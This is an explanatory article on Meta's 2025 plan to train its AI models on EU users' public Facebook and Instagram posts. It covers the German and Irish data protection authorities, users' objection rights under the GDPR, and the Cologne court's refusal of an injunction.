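# German data protection authorities and Meta's 2025 plan to train AI on EU user data

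## Meta's plan and the authorities that could act on it

In April 2025 Meta, the American company that owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would train its artificial intelligence models on what its adult users in the European Union had posted publicly on the two networks. Users who did not want their posts used had to object. Training began on 27 May. In the six weeks before that, German authorities and consumer groups urged people to object, a consumer association asked a court in Cologne for an injunction and lost, and the Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI, after its German name) prepared a temporary national ban and then dropped it. The dispute was over whether Meta had a legal basis for the training, which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law, requires for every use of personal data.

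### What Meta announced

On 14 April, Meta announced in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) that it would train its AI on public content from adults in the EU, "like public posts and comments", and on what people typed to its chatbot, Meta AI, which had reached the EU a month earlier. It excluded private messages with friends and family, and public data from the accounts of people under 18. Meta said only that training would start "soon". The next day, the Hamburg authority gave the start date as "the end of May" in the first version of its notice *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025).

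In its email to Facebook users, Meta described the material as everything they had shared publicly since opening their accounts. The HmbBfDI listed posts, comments, photos, videos and captions, "including all data from the past". Someone who had posted publicly since 2009 would have sixteen years of material included.

Meta was vaguer about which models it would train. The Hamburg authority named the chatbot and Llama, Meta's family of language models. Paulina Jo Pesch, a law professor at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, points out in *AI hot mess* that Llama is a general-purpose model that handles images as well as text. Meta also releases Llama openly for others to build on, so a holiday photo from Cologne could help shape software unrelated to Facebook or Europe.

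The exclusion of private messages is also narrower than the announcement suggests. Pesch found in September 2025 that Meta's objection page made an exception for chats in which someone "chooses to share those messages with our AIs". She reads the privacy policy as applying this exception to a voice message that the recipient has Meta's AI transcribe, even if the sender doesn't know.

Meta said it wanted European data to improve the quality of its models. It argued that models need to learn dialects, colloquialisms, "hyper-local knowledge" and how different countries use humour and sarcasm, and that they can learn these from what Europeans write. It added that Google and OpenAI had already trained on European users' data, and that it was being more open about the practice than most. A year earlier, Stefano Fratta (2024) had put Meta's case more strongly in *Building AI Technology for Europeans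 in a Transparent and Responsible Way*, arguing that without local information Meta could offer only "a second-rate experience", and so could not launch Meta AI in Europe for the time being.

That last claim did not hold up well. Meta launched the chatbot in the EU in March 2025, when, according to the Hamburg authority, it had not yet trained its AI on European users' Facebook and Instagram data. The chatbot may well have been worse without that data, but that is a weaker claim than saying Meta could not offer it without the data. The difference matters in law because Meta had chosen a legal basis that covers only necessary processing.

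### Asking first, or letting people object

The GDPR prohibits processing personal data unless one of the six legal bases in Article 6(1) applies. Two of them were relevant to Meta's plan.

Under the first, consent, a company may use only the data of people who say yes, so anyone who ignores its request is left out. Legitimate interest, in Article 6(1)(f), doesn't require the company to ask. It may use the data if it has a legitimate purpose, if it needs the data for that purpose, and if the interests of the people affected do not override its own. The company makes this assessment itself, and an authority or a court may later find that it was wrong. People have a right to object under Article 21, but if they do nothing, their data is included.

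So the choice of legal basis determines what happens to the data of everyone who does nothing. Meta's networks have some 400 million European users (noyb, 2024), and the number who do nothing probably determines how large the training set is. noyb, a privacy organisation founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, called opt-in consent the "logical choice" and the objection form "a farce". Fratta defended legitimate interest as the best balance between people's rights and the scale that AI training needs. If Meta had asked for consent, there would have been little to dispute, and Meta would very likely have had much less data to train on.

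noyb had two legal arguments beyond the general complaint. One was precedent: the EU's Court of Justice had already rejected Meta's claim to a legitimate interest in using personal data for advertising, and AI training was a broader use still. The other concerned special categories of data, meaning data on health, religion, politics, sexuality and the like. Article 9 GDPR forbids processing these unless a listed exception applies, and legitimate interest is not on the list. According to noyb, Meta had itself said that it could not tell such data apart from the rest. This second argument looks the harder one to answer, since a balancing test, however favourable to Meta, does not reach it.

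### Who supervises Meta

Under the GDPR, a company's lead authority is the one in the country where it has its main EU establishment. For Meta, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which can suspend or prohibit processing across the EU and the rest of the European Economic Area.

The Irish Data Protection Commission's record had drawn complaints well before 2025. David Meyer (2021), in *Hamburg privacy watchdog moves to block expanded WhatsApp data transfers to Facebook*, described other European authorities as losing patience with its failure to enforce the GDPR against large technology companies. noyb accused it of making "deals" with Meta. Pesch calls it notoriously friendly to the companies it supervises, but she also lists fines of €530 million against TikTok and €1.2 billion against Facebook, which don't fit that description well. The Facebook fine followed a binding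 decision by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body in which the national authorities agree on common positions.

The other national authorities send their views to the Irish authority, and Article 66 GDPR lets them take short emergency measures on their own territory. The Dutch, French and Italian authorities said in April 2025 that European authorities were working with the Irish authority to assess Meta's plan, according to *Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data*, a commentary from the weeks before training began.

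Germany has no single data protection authority. A federal commissioner (BfDI) supervises federal bodies and telecommunications providers, while the authorities of the 16 states supervise companies, as the professional association BvD explains in *The data protection supervisory authorities in Germany*. They coordinate in the Datenschutzkonferenz, a conference of the federal and state authorities that meets twice a year under a rotating chair, according to the BfDI's *Data Protection Conference* (2022). Hamburg's authority is responsible for Meta throughout Germany because Meta's German company, Facebook Germany GmbH, is there. The Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, gives the company's address in Hamburg's old town. Hamburg's commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, consults his colleagues in the other authorities on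 Meta. On 27 May 2025 he decided, in agreement with the other German authorities, not to pursue a ban, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Germany*.

Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which went to court in Cologne, is the publicly funded consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia. Press reports often mistake it for a regulator, but the state's data protection authority is a separate body. Even Pesch calls the association a "consumer protection agency", though elsewhere in the same article she counts it among the NGOs. TechRadar's *German consumer protection group calls on Meta to halt its AI training* (2025) describes it correctly. The association can send a company a cease-and-desist letter, as it did on 30 April 2025, and it can sue on consumers' behalf. It cannot issue orders or fines, so it could only compel Meta to act through a court.

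### The first attempt, in 2024

The April 2025 plan was Meta's second attempt. In March 2024, the company had told the Irish authority that it wanted to train its language model on public content from adults on Facebook and Instagram. From 22 May, it notified users of a new privacy policy that was to take effect on 26 June. According to Fratta, it sent more than two billion in-app notifications and emails.

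On 6 June noyb filed complaints in 11 European countries, including Germany, and asked the authorities to use their emergency powers. It read the new policy as letting Meta use, for any "AI technology", practically everything it had collected since 2007, public or not, except chats between individuals. Four days later Fratta described a much narrower plan to use adults' public posts, comments, photos and captions. He added that Meta expected to use other content in future, such as people's interactions with its AI features. The 2025 plan included those interactions.

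The pause came on 14 June, the day after Meta met with the Irish authority. Sources differ on who brought it about, though their accounts are compatible. The DPC (2024) welcomed a "decision by Meta" that followed "intensive engagement". Meta said that the Irish authority had requested the delay on behalf of its European counterparts, and called it "a step backwards for European innovation". Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland, Hamburg DPAs take action on Meta's AI training model* gives Hamburg a secondary role, and the Associated Press, in Fortune's *Meta is once again playing with fire in Europe* (2025), mentions only the activists. None of these accounts involves a formal order, so no authority had to take a position on whether the plan was legal.

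The Hamburg authority wrote in *AI training with personal data on Instagram and Facebook* (2024), which it updated after the pause, that the question of the legal basis "remains open". The European authorities were still working out whether Meta could rely on legitimate interest or needed explicit consent.

### The European opinion of December 2024

To settle this, the Irish authority asked the European Data Protection Board four questions about AI models in general on 4 September 2024: when a model counts as anonymous, how a company can show a legitimate interest in developing a model, how it can show a legitimate interest in using one, and what follows if the training was unlawful. In the second question, the authority distinguished third-party data, which a company buys or scrapes, from first-party data, which it collects from the people concerned. In the German dispute, "first-party data"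 came to mean content that adult users and institutions had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram.

The answer, the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), followed on 17 December. The Board began by recalling that the GDPR does not rank its legal bases. Consent is therefore not the default from which a company must justify departing, and legitimate interest can in principle support AI training. It then set out three steps, all of which a company has to pass:

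1. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. Developing a conversational assistant can qualify.
2. The processing must be necessary. If the company could reach the same goal with a model that involves no personal data, it fails here, and authorities should look hard at the sheer amount of data.
3. The interests and rights of the people affected must not override the company's interest. Much depends on what those people could reasonably expect, which in turn depends on whether the data was public, what privacy settings the service offered, and whether people know that their data is online at all. A line in a privacy policy does not necessarily create the expectation.

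A company that seems likely to fail the third step can add safeguards to change the result. One of the Board's examples is letting people opt out unconditionally before processing starts. This goes further than Article 21, under which people must object on grounds relating to their particular situation and the company can refuse if it shows compelling reasons. But the Board warned that measures the GDPR already requires do not count as safeguards for this purpose.

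The opinion also bears on noyb's argument from precedent. The Board noted that in the advertising case, the Court of Justice had not ruled out "product improvement" as a legitimate interest, but had doubted that, given the scale of the processing, it could outweigh the interests of users who did not expect it. Meta could therefore still argue that it has a legitimate interest in improving its products, though the Court's doubt weakens that argument.

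The Board's opinion offered a framework, left national authorities to assess specific models case by case, and did not assess Meta's plan. Yet Meta said in its April 2025 announcement that the Board had "affirmed that our original approach met our legal obligations". The opinion also expressly set aside several matters, including special categories of data. On those it only repeated the Court's position that where a company collects sensitive and harmless data together and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the Article 9 prohibition, unless an exception applies. Meta could fairly claim only that its choice of legal basis was not wrong from the start. Lawyers who advise companies read the opinion in much the same way. *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, by Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues, reported that organisations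 welcomed the confirmation of legitimate interest but had hoped for more practical answers.

### The Irish statement of 21 May 2025

After the opinion, Meta revised its proposal and sent the Irish authority new documents. The authority gathered comments from its European counterparts and made recommendations. It published the result on 21 May 2025, six days before training was due to start (DPC, 2025). Meta had rewritten its notices to users and given them more time. It had simplified the objection form, made it work inside the apps and in every European country, and kept it open for more than a year. It had also updated its measures for removing identifying details from the data and for filtering the training sets and the models' output, and had redone its risk assessments, including the one for legitimate interest.

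The notices and risk assessments on this list are at least partly what the GDPR requires of any company in Meta's position. The filters, the removal of identifying details and the early chance to opt out are closer to the Board's idea of real safeguards. The list is also hard to reconcile with Meta's claim about its "original approach", since the Irish authority had found problems with that approach and the 2025 plan was different.

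The authority neither prohibited the training nor declared it lawful. Its statement contains no finding that Meta can lawfully train if it takes certain measures, although Pesch's timeline summarises it that way and people have often read it as declaring the training lawful. Pesch more convincingly objects that the document is a single page, cites no provision of the GDPR, and appeared the night before the hearing in Cologne. The statement describes what Meta changed, but not whether or how the authority weighed users' interests against the company's.

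The Irish authority asked Meta for a report instead of issuing a ruling. Meta had to evaluate how well its safeguards worked and whether they were appropriate, and report back in October 2025, more than four months after the training was due to start. The authority told users that in the meantime they could object or switch their public posts to private.

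## How users were told to object, and what an objection did

German authorities had been telling people to object since Meta's first attempt. On 12 June 2024, after numerous enquiries and several complaints, the HmbBfDI issued a press release that opened with Fuchs's advice to "Object before June 26." His reasons were that nobody could simply reverse a large language model's training and that many legal and factual questions were still open. Meta paused its plan two days later, and the deadline lapsed.

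Pesch recalls that in 2024 Meta had hidden the objection form so well in its apps' settings that content creators and media outlets shared step-by-step guides. When the HmbBfDI published new guidance on 15 April 2025, the day after Meta's announcement, it acknowledged that objecting had become easier. It said that people who didn't mind Meta using their public posts needed to do nothing, and that anyone who wanted to object had to do so before the end of May.

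*Meta Platforms will Daten seiner europäischen Kunden zum Training von KI-Diensten nutzen* (2025), published on 29 April by the Landesbeauftragte für den Datenschutz Sachsen-Anhalt, repeated much of the Hamburg authority's text and sent readers to Hamburg's website for the details. *KI* (2025), published by Bremen's Landesbeauftragter für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit on 22 May, five days before the training was due to start, went further than Hamburg by recommending that everyone in Bremen object.

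The consumer associations were less neutral. According to the news site tuenews, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which was by then seeking its injunction, also offered links to the objection forms and detailed instructions on its website. Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg called the use of people's data without their active consent unacceptable. Its guide *KI-Training bei Meta und Co* (2025), dated the day training began, takes readers through the menus of both apps and notes that only people who had objected by 26 May had kept their data out completely. It also lists scrolling behaviour, likes and friends lists among the training data, which neither Meta nor the Hamburg authority had done. The guide seems to confuse training language models with the algorithms that choose what people see in their feeds.

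In both 2024 and 2025, the authorities wanted people to object before training began because a trained model has no separate entry for each post that could be deleted. Training adjusts the model's numerical weights in many small steps, spreading each post's influence across those weights along with the influence of everyone else's posts. The Hamburg authority wrote that current technology cannot remove the influence of training data from a finished model. Meta can leave a post out of the next model it trains, but this doesn't change the models it has already trained or the copies of Llama that other people have downloaded.

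### How the forms worked

Meta provided separate objection forms for Facebook and Instagram, and people could also object inside the apps. According to the HmbBfDI's Q&A of 27 May 2025, one objection covered all the accounts a person had linked in Meta's Accounts Centre, but they had to object separately for each unlinked account.

The form had an optional field for reasons. Meta then confirmed the objection in a pop-up or by email, and the authority said the objection took effect at that point. An objection from 2024 still counted if Meta had confirmed it at the time. Anyone without a confirmation had to object again. People who objected could keep using the chatbot.

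Pesch, a severe critic of the training, concedes that Meta gave users more say than its rivals did by announcing the training and letting them object. Users of X mostly learned from a viral post that xAI was training its model Grok on their tweets, and LinkedIn reportedly began training before updating its privacy policy. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the Cologne court also counted it in Meta's favour that users could object before training began, and considered this option effective.

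### Whom the forms left out

An objection covered an account rather than a person. Meta could use a photo of someone on another person's account unless that account's holder had objected. The Hamburg authority could only suggest asking the account holder to object or delete the picture. In September 2025 Pesch found that Meta itself said it might still train on information about people who had objected if that information appeared in other users' public posts or captions.

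Schools, sports clubs and companies also post people's names and pictures. According to Pesch, nobody can object to the use of personal data that these institutions' accounts share. If she is right, the only remedy left for someone who appears in such a post is to ask the institution to take it down.

People without an account were even worse off. The Hamburg authority had warned in June 2024 that Meta also bought data from other companies for training and might already have used it, so these people could only object afterwards. Meta has a separate form for them, which covers data from the public internet and licensed sources, and asks them for more detail and supporting documents. The form doesn't seem to help someone whose friend posts a picture of them on Instagram. Pesch says Meta has no procedure for that case, whether or not the person in the picture has an account.

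Meta had excluded accounts of people under 18, but according to Saxony-Anhalt's commissioner, the exclusion covered only accounts whose holders had registered as minors. A fourteen-year-old who gave a false date of birth to register as an adult is therefore not excluded, and Pesch sees no effective protection for such accounts.

Accounts from May and September 2025 differ on whether users could object to Meta training on their chatbot conversations. On 27 May, the Hamburg authority said that Meta also trained on what people typed to its chatbots and that users could not object to this. By 20 September, the form that Pesch reproduces covered "your interactions with AI at Meta features" as well as public posts. She doesn't say when that wording appeared, so Meta may have widened the form over the summer, or the authority may have been mistaken in May. According to the form, people who had already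 objected didn't need to do so again. This suggests that Meta extended older objections to chats, though it is unclear from what date.

### One user, two dates

A hypothetical user with one Facebook account posted a public photo of a friend in 2019, commented on a school's public page, and chatted with Meta AI in April 2025. The table compares what happens if she objects on 20 May 2025, a week before training starts, or on 10 June, two weeks after.

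| | Objects on 20 May | Objects on 10 June |
|---|---|---|
| Photo of the friend, on her account | Stays out of training | Available to Meta for two weeks, then out of future training |
| Her comment on the school's page | Probably stays out | Probably the same as the photo |
| Her chat with Meta AI | No protection in May; the form covers chats by September | No protection in June; the form covers chats by September |

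On 20 May her objection also protects her friend, at least for this photo, even though he has not objected himself. If he had objected and she had not, Meta could have used the photo.

It is less certain that her objection covers the comment, but it should, because Meta's form lists comments among a user's public information regardless of whose page they are on. If the school replies to her by name or quotes her in its own post, however, that text comes from the school's account and her objection does not cover it.

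If she waits until 10 June to object, she has no obvious way to find out whether Meta used the photo in the two weeks before. If it did, her objection won't change the resulting model. The authorities also disagreed about what a late objection does from then on. Hamburg said it is effective for future training, which would keep the 2019 photo out of the next model. Bremen's commissioner wrote that it protects only what the user publishes after objecting, which would let Meta keep using the photo indefinitely. Hamburg is more likely to be right, because it is the German authority responsible for Meta and Article 21 makes no exception for older posts.

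### How many people objected

Neither Meta nor the authorities appear to have published a count of objections. The available evidence is indirect and mostly concerns how annoyed or well informed people were.

The Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI) received a record 4,220 complaints in 2025, up 62% from 2,607 the year before, according to its annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025* (2026). Complaints about social networks almost tripled. These figures do not include objections, which go to Meta, and someone who objected successfully may have had no reason to complain to the authority.

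The authority has also given different explanations for the increase. In January 2026 it attributed the rise in complaints about social media and dating platforms mainly to Meta's AI training and to Meta making users either pay or consent to the use of their data, according to MLex's *Hamburg data watchdog sees record GDPR complaints in 2025* (2026). In his foreword to the annual report two months later, Fuchs doesn't mention the training. He writes that chatbots now help people recognise a data protection problem and draft a complaint, though they often wrongly assure them that they are in the right. He thinks this explains the trend, but he blames the jump largely on bad customer service, with users who want to delete an account going round in circles with a support bot. Meta's training was probably one of several causes, but the authority gives no figure for its share.

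A survey for noyb (2025) comes closer to the question. noyb commissioned the Gallup Institute to ask 1,000 Meta users in Germany about the training, and published the results on 7 August 2025:

- 7% wanted Meta to use their data for AI training (10% of men and 4% of women).
- 27% had not heard of Meta's plans.
- 40% of Instagram users remembered the notification in the app, and 39% of Facebook users remembered the email.
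- Among people aged 16 to 30, only 21% remembered Meta informing them, against 48% of those over 60.

noyb was considering a class action against Meta at the time, so it had an interest in the result. It used the survey to argue that users had no reasonable expectation of the training, which matters for legitimate interest. The 27% support that argument better than the 7% do, since people can expect something without wanting it. noyb also applied the German figure to at least 274 million Meta users across the EU and concluded that some 68 million had never heard of the change. That is a guess, because news coverage and official warnings differed from country to country.

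The most telling result for the German campaigns is the gap between the roughly three quarters who had heard of the plan and the about 40% who remembered hearing about it from Meta. Some will have forgotten the notification, but many must have learned of the plan from the news, friends, or an authority or consumer group. noyb does not report how many of them then objected. MLex's *German consumer office asks users for opinion on Meta's AI training rollout* (2025) reports that Verbraucherzentrale NRW opened its own survey on 24 July 2025, asking among other things whether users had noticed Meta's use of their data. The consumer group does not appear to have published the results.

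### The terms of October 2026

In October 2026 the objection forms attracted attention again because of a change to Meta's terms for business accounts. *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (Cole, 2026) reports that the new terms would have let Meta use content from websites connected to such an account to "develop, improve, research, train" its products. After protests from artists and small businesses, Meta moved the effective date from 30 October to 20 November, then deleted the word "train" and limited the permission to advertising and business products. Cole points out that the revised terms still gave Meta a good deal of leeway.

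German publishers were alarmed because the terms covered pages that business accounts linked to, possibly including paywalled articles. The terms would have applied automatically to anyone who kept using the platforms. Two publishers' associations asked the European Commission to examine them under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that sets special duties for very large platforms. In *Meta ändert AGB* (Kettemann, Spiecker genannt Döhmann and colleagues, 2026), a collection of expert comments, the law professor Matthias Kettemann argues that someone who shares a link cannot give Meta rights they don't have, and that a clause licensing a publisher's whole archive would be invalid under German law. He adds that a court would establish this only after Meta's crawlers had collected the material. A late objection has much the same problem.

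Users in the EU could still object, and several explained how to Cole's readers in posts that showed Meta's confirmation. Meta's help pages offered separate options for Meta AI's use of a person's information and for information from third parties. Cole's own attempt failed. Her accounts are American, and even when she used software to appear to be in London and then in Belgium, Meta's site displayed a message that the form was available only in certain regions. She also writes, wrongly, that the GDPR requires explicit consent. Meta relies on legitimate interest instead, which is why it offers an objection.

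It is doubtful that an objection would have achieved much against the new terms. The GDPR protects individuals, so a publishing company has no right to object under it, though a freelance illustrator whose website identifies her may have one. The form Pesch reproduced in 2025 covers public information from Meta's own products, not from outside websites. The option for third-party information looks like a better fit, but Meta had not said that this option would apply to pages it crawled under the terms.

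The question became less pressing on 5 November, when Meta postponed the new terms indefinitely, according to *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* (Tameez, 2026). But the older advertising terms remain in force, and *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* (Southern, 2026) notes that they already let Meta crawl advertisers' websites, including for AI training.

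## The Cologne court refuses an injunction

Meta did not comply with Verbraucherzentrale NRW's cease-and-desist letter of 30 April 2025. On 12 May the association applied to the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an interim injunction, a fast court order based on a summary review that does not decide the merits of a case. The court heard case 15 UKl 2/25 on 22 May and ruled for Meta the next day, four days before training began. The judgment was final, according to heise online's *Urgent decision*, but either side could still start main proceedings.

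### What the association asked for

The association wanted the court to stop Meta from relying on legitimate interest to train AI on personal data that consumers had published on Facebook and Instagram. Each breach of the injunction could have cost Meta up to €250,000. As a fallback, the association asked the court to stop Meta from merging data from the two networks without users' consent. The application covered only first-party data, so the court did not decide whether Meta could train on people's conversations with its chatbot. According to the headnote in OLG Köln's *KI-Trainingsdatensatz* (2025), German courts could hear the data protection claim because the people affected live in Germany, even though Meta's European company is in Dublin.

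In interim proceedings, a party only has to show that a fact is slightly more likely than not, whereas in a main case it has to convince the judges fully. The Cologne judges also had no time to refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice or to ask the European Commission for its opinion.

Facts need less proof in interim injunction proceedings than in a normal case, which helped Meta because it had to prove that it needed the data. According to noyb's *Meta AI* (2025), Max Schrems said on the day of the ruling that an applicant has to prove much more for an interim injunction than in a normal case. His claim is more defensible if he meant that judges hesitate to stop a company while the law is unsettled.

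Much of Meta's evidence came from written statements by one of its product directors. The court treated these as affirmations in lieu of an oath, and making a false one is a crime in Germany. Pesch reports that the statements did not meet the formal requirements and that the association's side pointed this out at the hearing. She accepts that the court could have considered informal statements, but objects that it relied on them so heavily without explaining why, even though their author lives in California and has little reason to fear prosecution in Germany. She does not suggest that the statements were false.

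### The hearing

The official minutes are three pages long and record almost nothing of the discussion. Pesch's much fuller description relies on two people who were present, one involved on the plaintiff's side and the other an independent observer. She says their accounts agreed.

By their account, the hearing lasted six hours, three of them spent on a European Commission decision about Meta under the Digital Markets Act. Meta said the decision supported its case but would not hand it over, citing business secrets. The judges suggested that Meta delay the training by two or three months or begin with data from only one network. Meta refused and said using one network was impossible. It eventually emailed an excerpt of the decision that was less than two pages long. After reading it, the judges said Meta's plan would clearly violate the Act, but the next day they ruled that it did not.

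Pesch asks whether the judges were overwhelmed or felt pressure not to hinder European AI. She concedes that a court is not bound by what it says at a hearing, and that second thoughts are normal in a complicated case. Her account is good evidence that the judges changed their minds, but little evidence of why.

### Whether Meta needed the data

The court applied the usual three-part test for legitimate interest, and Meta easily met the first part. A commercial interest can be legitimate, and Meta had described a specific product, an assistant that answers questions in chats, helps people plan a holiday or draft a text, makes images and audio, and takes account of regional customs. The interest was also current rather than speculative, because Meta was about to start training.

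The second part was necessity. Meta had to show that the data would serve its purpose and that no less intrusive method would work equally well. Verbraucherzentrale NRW proposed three alternatives: using anonymised data, synthetic data (computer-generated text and images), or only the conversations people have with Meta's chatbot. It also argued that Meta had to justify each item in the training set.

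The court accepted that Meta had examined synthetic data and found it less suitable, according to Taylor Wessing. It held that nobody could fully and reliably anonymise the volume of data needed. It saw no sufficiently reliable alternative, so it also rejected the proposal to use only chatbot conversations. It refused to set conditions that no company could meet, because legitimate interest would then never support AI training, contrary to the European opinion of December 2024. The judges also considered scraping the open web, but thought it would intrude further on people's rights and suit Meta's regional aims less well.

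noyb had attacked the same point a week before the hearing. In the press release on its own cease-and-desist letter to Meta, noyb argued that Meta could ask for consent and that 10% of users would be enough to learn Europe's languages. It added that OpenAI and Mistral had built better models without any access to social media data. The comparison with competitors is a fair challenge to the idea that Meta needed everyone's posts, though noyb gives no basis for the 10%. Pesch raises a more basic doubt, that probably nobody, including Meta, knew whether these posts would improve the model much. The court had "no doubts" that they would help. On this question a main case, with experts and a higher standard of proof, could plausibly go differently.

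### Old posts and new posts

The third part of the test was the balance of interests. The court distinguished between posts made before and after 26 June 2024 when assessing what users could reasonably expect at the time they posted.

The court held that anyone who posted publicly after 26 June 2024 had to expect AI training, because Meta had announced on 10 June that it would start on the 26th. For a person's own posts from then on, this was enough to decide the balance in Meta's favour. The date is an odd choice because Meta had announced a pause on 14 June, so someone who posted in July 2024 would last have heard that the plan was on hold. The court answered that Meta's general intention had become clear. The Hamburg commissioner, whom the court also heard, would have preferred 27 May 2025 as the cutoff.

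The court found no such expectation for older posts. For a long time, most people knew nothing about AI training. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, they might have expected companies to scrape the open web, but Facebook's and Instagram's terms prohibit scraping. The court also refused to base what users should expect on industry practice.

Meta won on the older posts anyway, mainly because users could keep them out of the training by making them private or objecting. The court thought about six weeks was long enough to decide. It relied on Meta's statement that the objection forms worked, apart from the usual error rates, and treated the association's examples of failures as isolated cases. It also gave Meta's interest extra weight because the EU's AI Act aims to make Europe a leader in trustworthy AI.

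The judges found Meta's emails and notifications clear, but they had no figures on how many people had noticed them. Users' ability to object decided the balance of interests on old posts, but it did not protect the German users who, according to noyb's later survey, had not heard of the plan.

### People who could not object

The court acknowledged that the objection forms did not help people whose friends or schools had posted about them. It also accepted that pictures of children posted by adults and institutions could enter the training set, even though Meta excluded minors' accounts.

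The court also accepted that a model can memorise personal data and reproduce it, that people can't see how such a model works, and that Meta could delete data from a finished model only to a limited extent. Meta had taken measures against this, and said it removed or broke up direct identifiers, including full names, phone numbers, postal addresses, bank details and number plates, before training. heise online's *Cologne ruling* points out that Meta did not conceal faces in photos, and both sides agreed that the data was not anonymous.

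The court still considered the harm to these people fairly small because the posts were already public and search engines could find them. A detail that appears once in a huge training set, and that Meta does not train on repeatedly, will probably not resurface. Meta also promised at the hearing to leave deleted data out of later training, so that it would gradually fade.

Pesch finds this far too confident. She cites studies from 2021 to 2025 in which researchers extracted training data, including personal contact information, from models such as GPT-2, Llama and Claude. She also worries that a model may generate false statements about the people in its training data. The court's argument about scale is plausible for a stranger in the background of one holiday photo, but weaker for someone whose school, sports club and relatives all post about them by name.

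Pesch also thinks the judges did not realise Meta was training Llama, a general-purpose model, but this is overstated. Although they never name Llama, the judges record that Meta was developing a model that would work independently of its networks and be available to everyone. They gave little weight to this when they estimated the risk.

### Sensitive data about other people

Special categories of data were the harder problem for Meta. The judges accepted that the training set would certainly contain some, and that the Court of Justice's rule on mixed datasets therefore applied to the whole set unless Meta could rely on an exception.

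One exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. The court applied it to what users publicly post about their own health or politics, but could not apply it to what they post about others, because people can give up this protection only for themselves. For example, the exception does not cover a woman's public post about her brother's depression, because he did not make that information public himself.

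The court nevertheless held that the prohibition first needed "activation". Meta was not in breach before the brother asked for his data to be removed from the post or the training set. The judges took this from a 2019 ruling on search engines, in which the Court of Justice held that Article 9 binds an operator only once the affected person has made a request and the operator has examined it. Freshfields' *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta's AI training* (2025) instead traces the idea to the earlier Google/Costeja ruling.

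The judges supported the comparison with the AI Act. EU legislators knew that generative AI needs enormous amounts of data and that such data always includes sensitive information. Because they created no special permission for this kind of training, the court concluded that they must have thought it was already legal.

Pesch calls this the most irritating part of the judgment, because she thinks the court indirectly let legitimate interest justify the use of sensitive data. She adds that sensitive data can make a model biased, which matters if someone later uses the model to help decide whom to hire. Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, Germany's federal data protection commissioner, called the decision "unbelievable", according to heise online.

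The comparison with search engines has a further weakness. A search engine can remove a link when someone complains, but Meta can't remove the sister's post from a model it has already trained. The brother is also unlikely to complain about a post he may never have seen. The argument from the AI Act is weak too, because the court had held earlier in the judgment that the Act does not affect the GDPR.

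The best defence is a practical one from Freshfields, a law firm whose briefing does not disclose whether it acted for Meta. The firm argues that a blanket ban would make AI training in Europe virtually impossible. Opt-in consent, which noyb proposes, would not help much here either, because the sister cannot consent for her brother. A literal reading of Article 9 would therefore also catch a company that had asked all its users for consent.

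This argument is a strong case for changing the law but a much weaker reading of the existing law, because Article 9 lists its exceptions and training on bulk data is not among them. Valentino Halim, a business lawyer who welcomed the outcome, told heise online that parts of the reasoning were quite surprising, and left open whether the Court of Justice would agree. The Cologne judges themselves wrote that they would have to consider referring the question to the Court of Justice in main proceedings.

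### Pooling Facebook and Instagram

Article 5(2)(b) of the Digital Markets Act prohibits a very large platform company from combining personal data from two of its main services without the user's consent. Facebook and Instagram are both main services, and Meta planned to put posts from both into one training set.

The court held that this was not "combining", which it read as deliberately linking one person's Facebook data with the same person's Instagram data. Meta was putting partly de-identified fragments from millions of people into an unsorted pool. The judges pointed to the rule's origin in a German competition case about Facebook building user profiles from several sources. They also argued that asking a user for consent makes sense only if the rule concerns that user's own data. The excerpt from the Commission's decision also described combining as something done with data of the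 same person.

The court acknowledged that there was a case for applying the Digital Markets Act to the pooling of data for AI training. The Act is meant to stop the largest platforms from exploiting the advantage of owning several data sources, and some German legal scholars had already written that it covers such pooling.

Pesch builds on that admission. She argues that if a rule's purpose and wording both fit the case, a court needs a good reason to read it more narrowly, and that it doesn't matter that legislators weren't thinking of AI. She cites an article by Künstner in the journal *Computer und Recht* that also criticises the court's logic. Her reply on consent is less persuasive. She notes that the Act allows consent only where users can choose a less personalised alternative, but this suggests that the rule is about personalisation, which is close to what the court said.

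Commentators also disagree about the Commission's decision, which was published in full on 18 June 2025. Freshfields writes that the decision distinguishes user-level combinations from the use of de-identified data for purposes such as AI training. Pesch writes that the decision concerns targeted advertising and does not elaborate on the scope of the rule. The judges had been more cautious than Freshfields, noting that the excerpt left open whether its definition was complete.

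This question is harder to decide than the one about Article 9. The court's reading coherently explains where the rule came from, but Pesch's better fits the Act's purpose. Specialists were still discussing the question a year later. Bauermeister (2026), in *Presentation "AI Training with user date and the Digital Markets Act"*, describes a talk that the ruling prompted her to give to a committee of German intellectual property lawyers.

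Verbraucherzentrale NRW had not relied on the neighbouring rule, Article 5(2)(c), which restricts using one service's data in another. The next plaintiff did.

### The lawsuits that followed

Stichting Onderzoek Marktinformatie (SOMI), a Dutch consumer foundation, used the same law firm as Verbraucherzentrale NRW. It applied for an injunction in Schleswig on 27 June 2025, a month after training had begun. It made a further claim under the Digital Markets Act and asked for a separate ban on training with sensitive data without explicit consent.

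The Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court (2025) dismissed the application on 12 August without deciding whether the training was legal. German law presumes that such cases are urgent, but a plaintiff who waits too long loses that presumption. SOMI had known of the plan since April, when it received Meta's notice through its own Facebook account, and could have sued before the training started.

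SOMI replied that Meta's announcement had been too vague, and that Meta's plan to also use the data for AI outside its networks became clear only at the Cologne hearing. Pesch adds that a threatened violation and an ongoing one are legally different, so a plaintiff who does not sue over the first should still be able to bring an urgent case over the second. The Schleswig judges thought the April announcement already covered everything SOMI complained about. Their approach is understandable for a procedure reserved for emergencies, but it left consumer groups only the six weeks before training began to bring an urgent case, when they knew least about what Meta would do.

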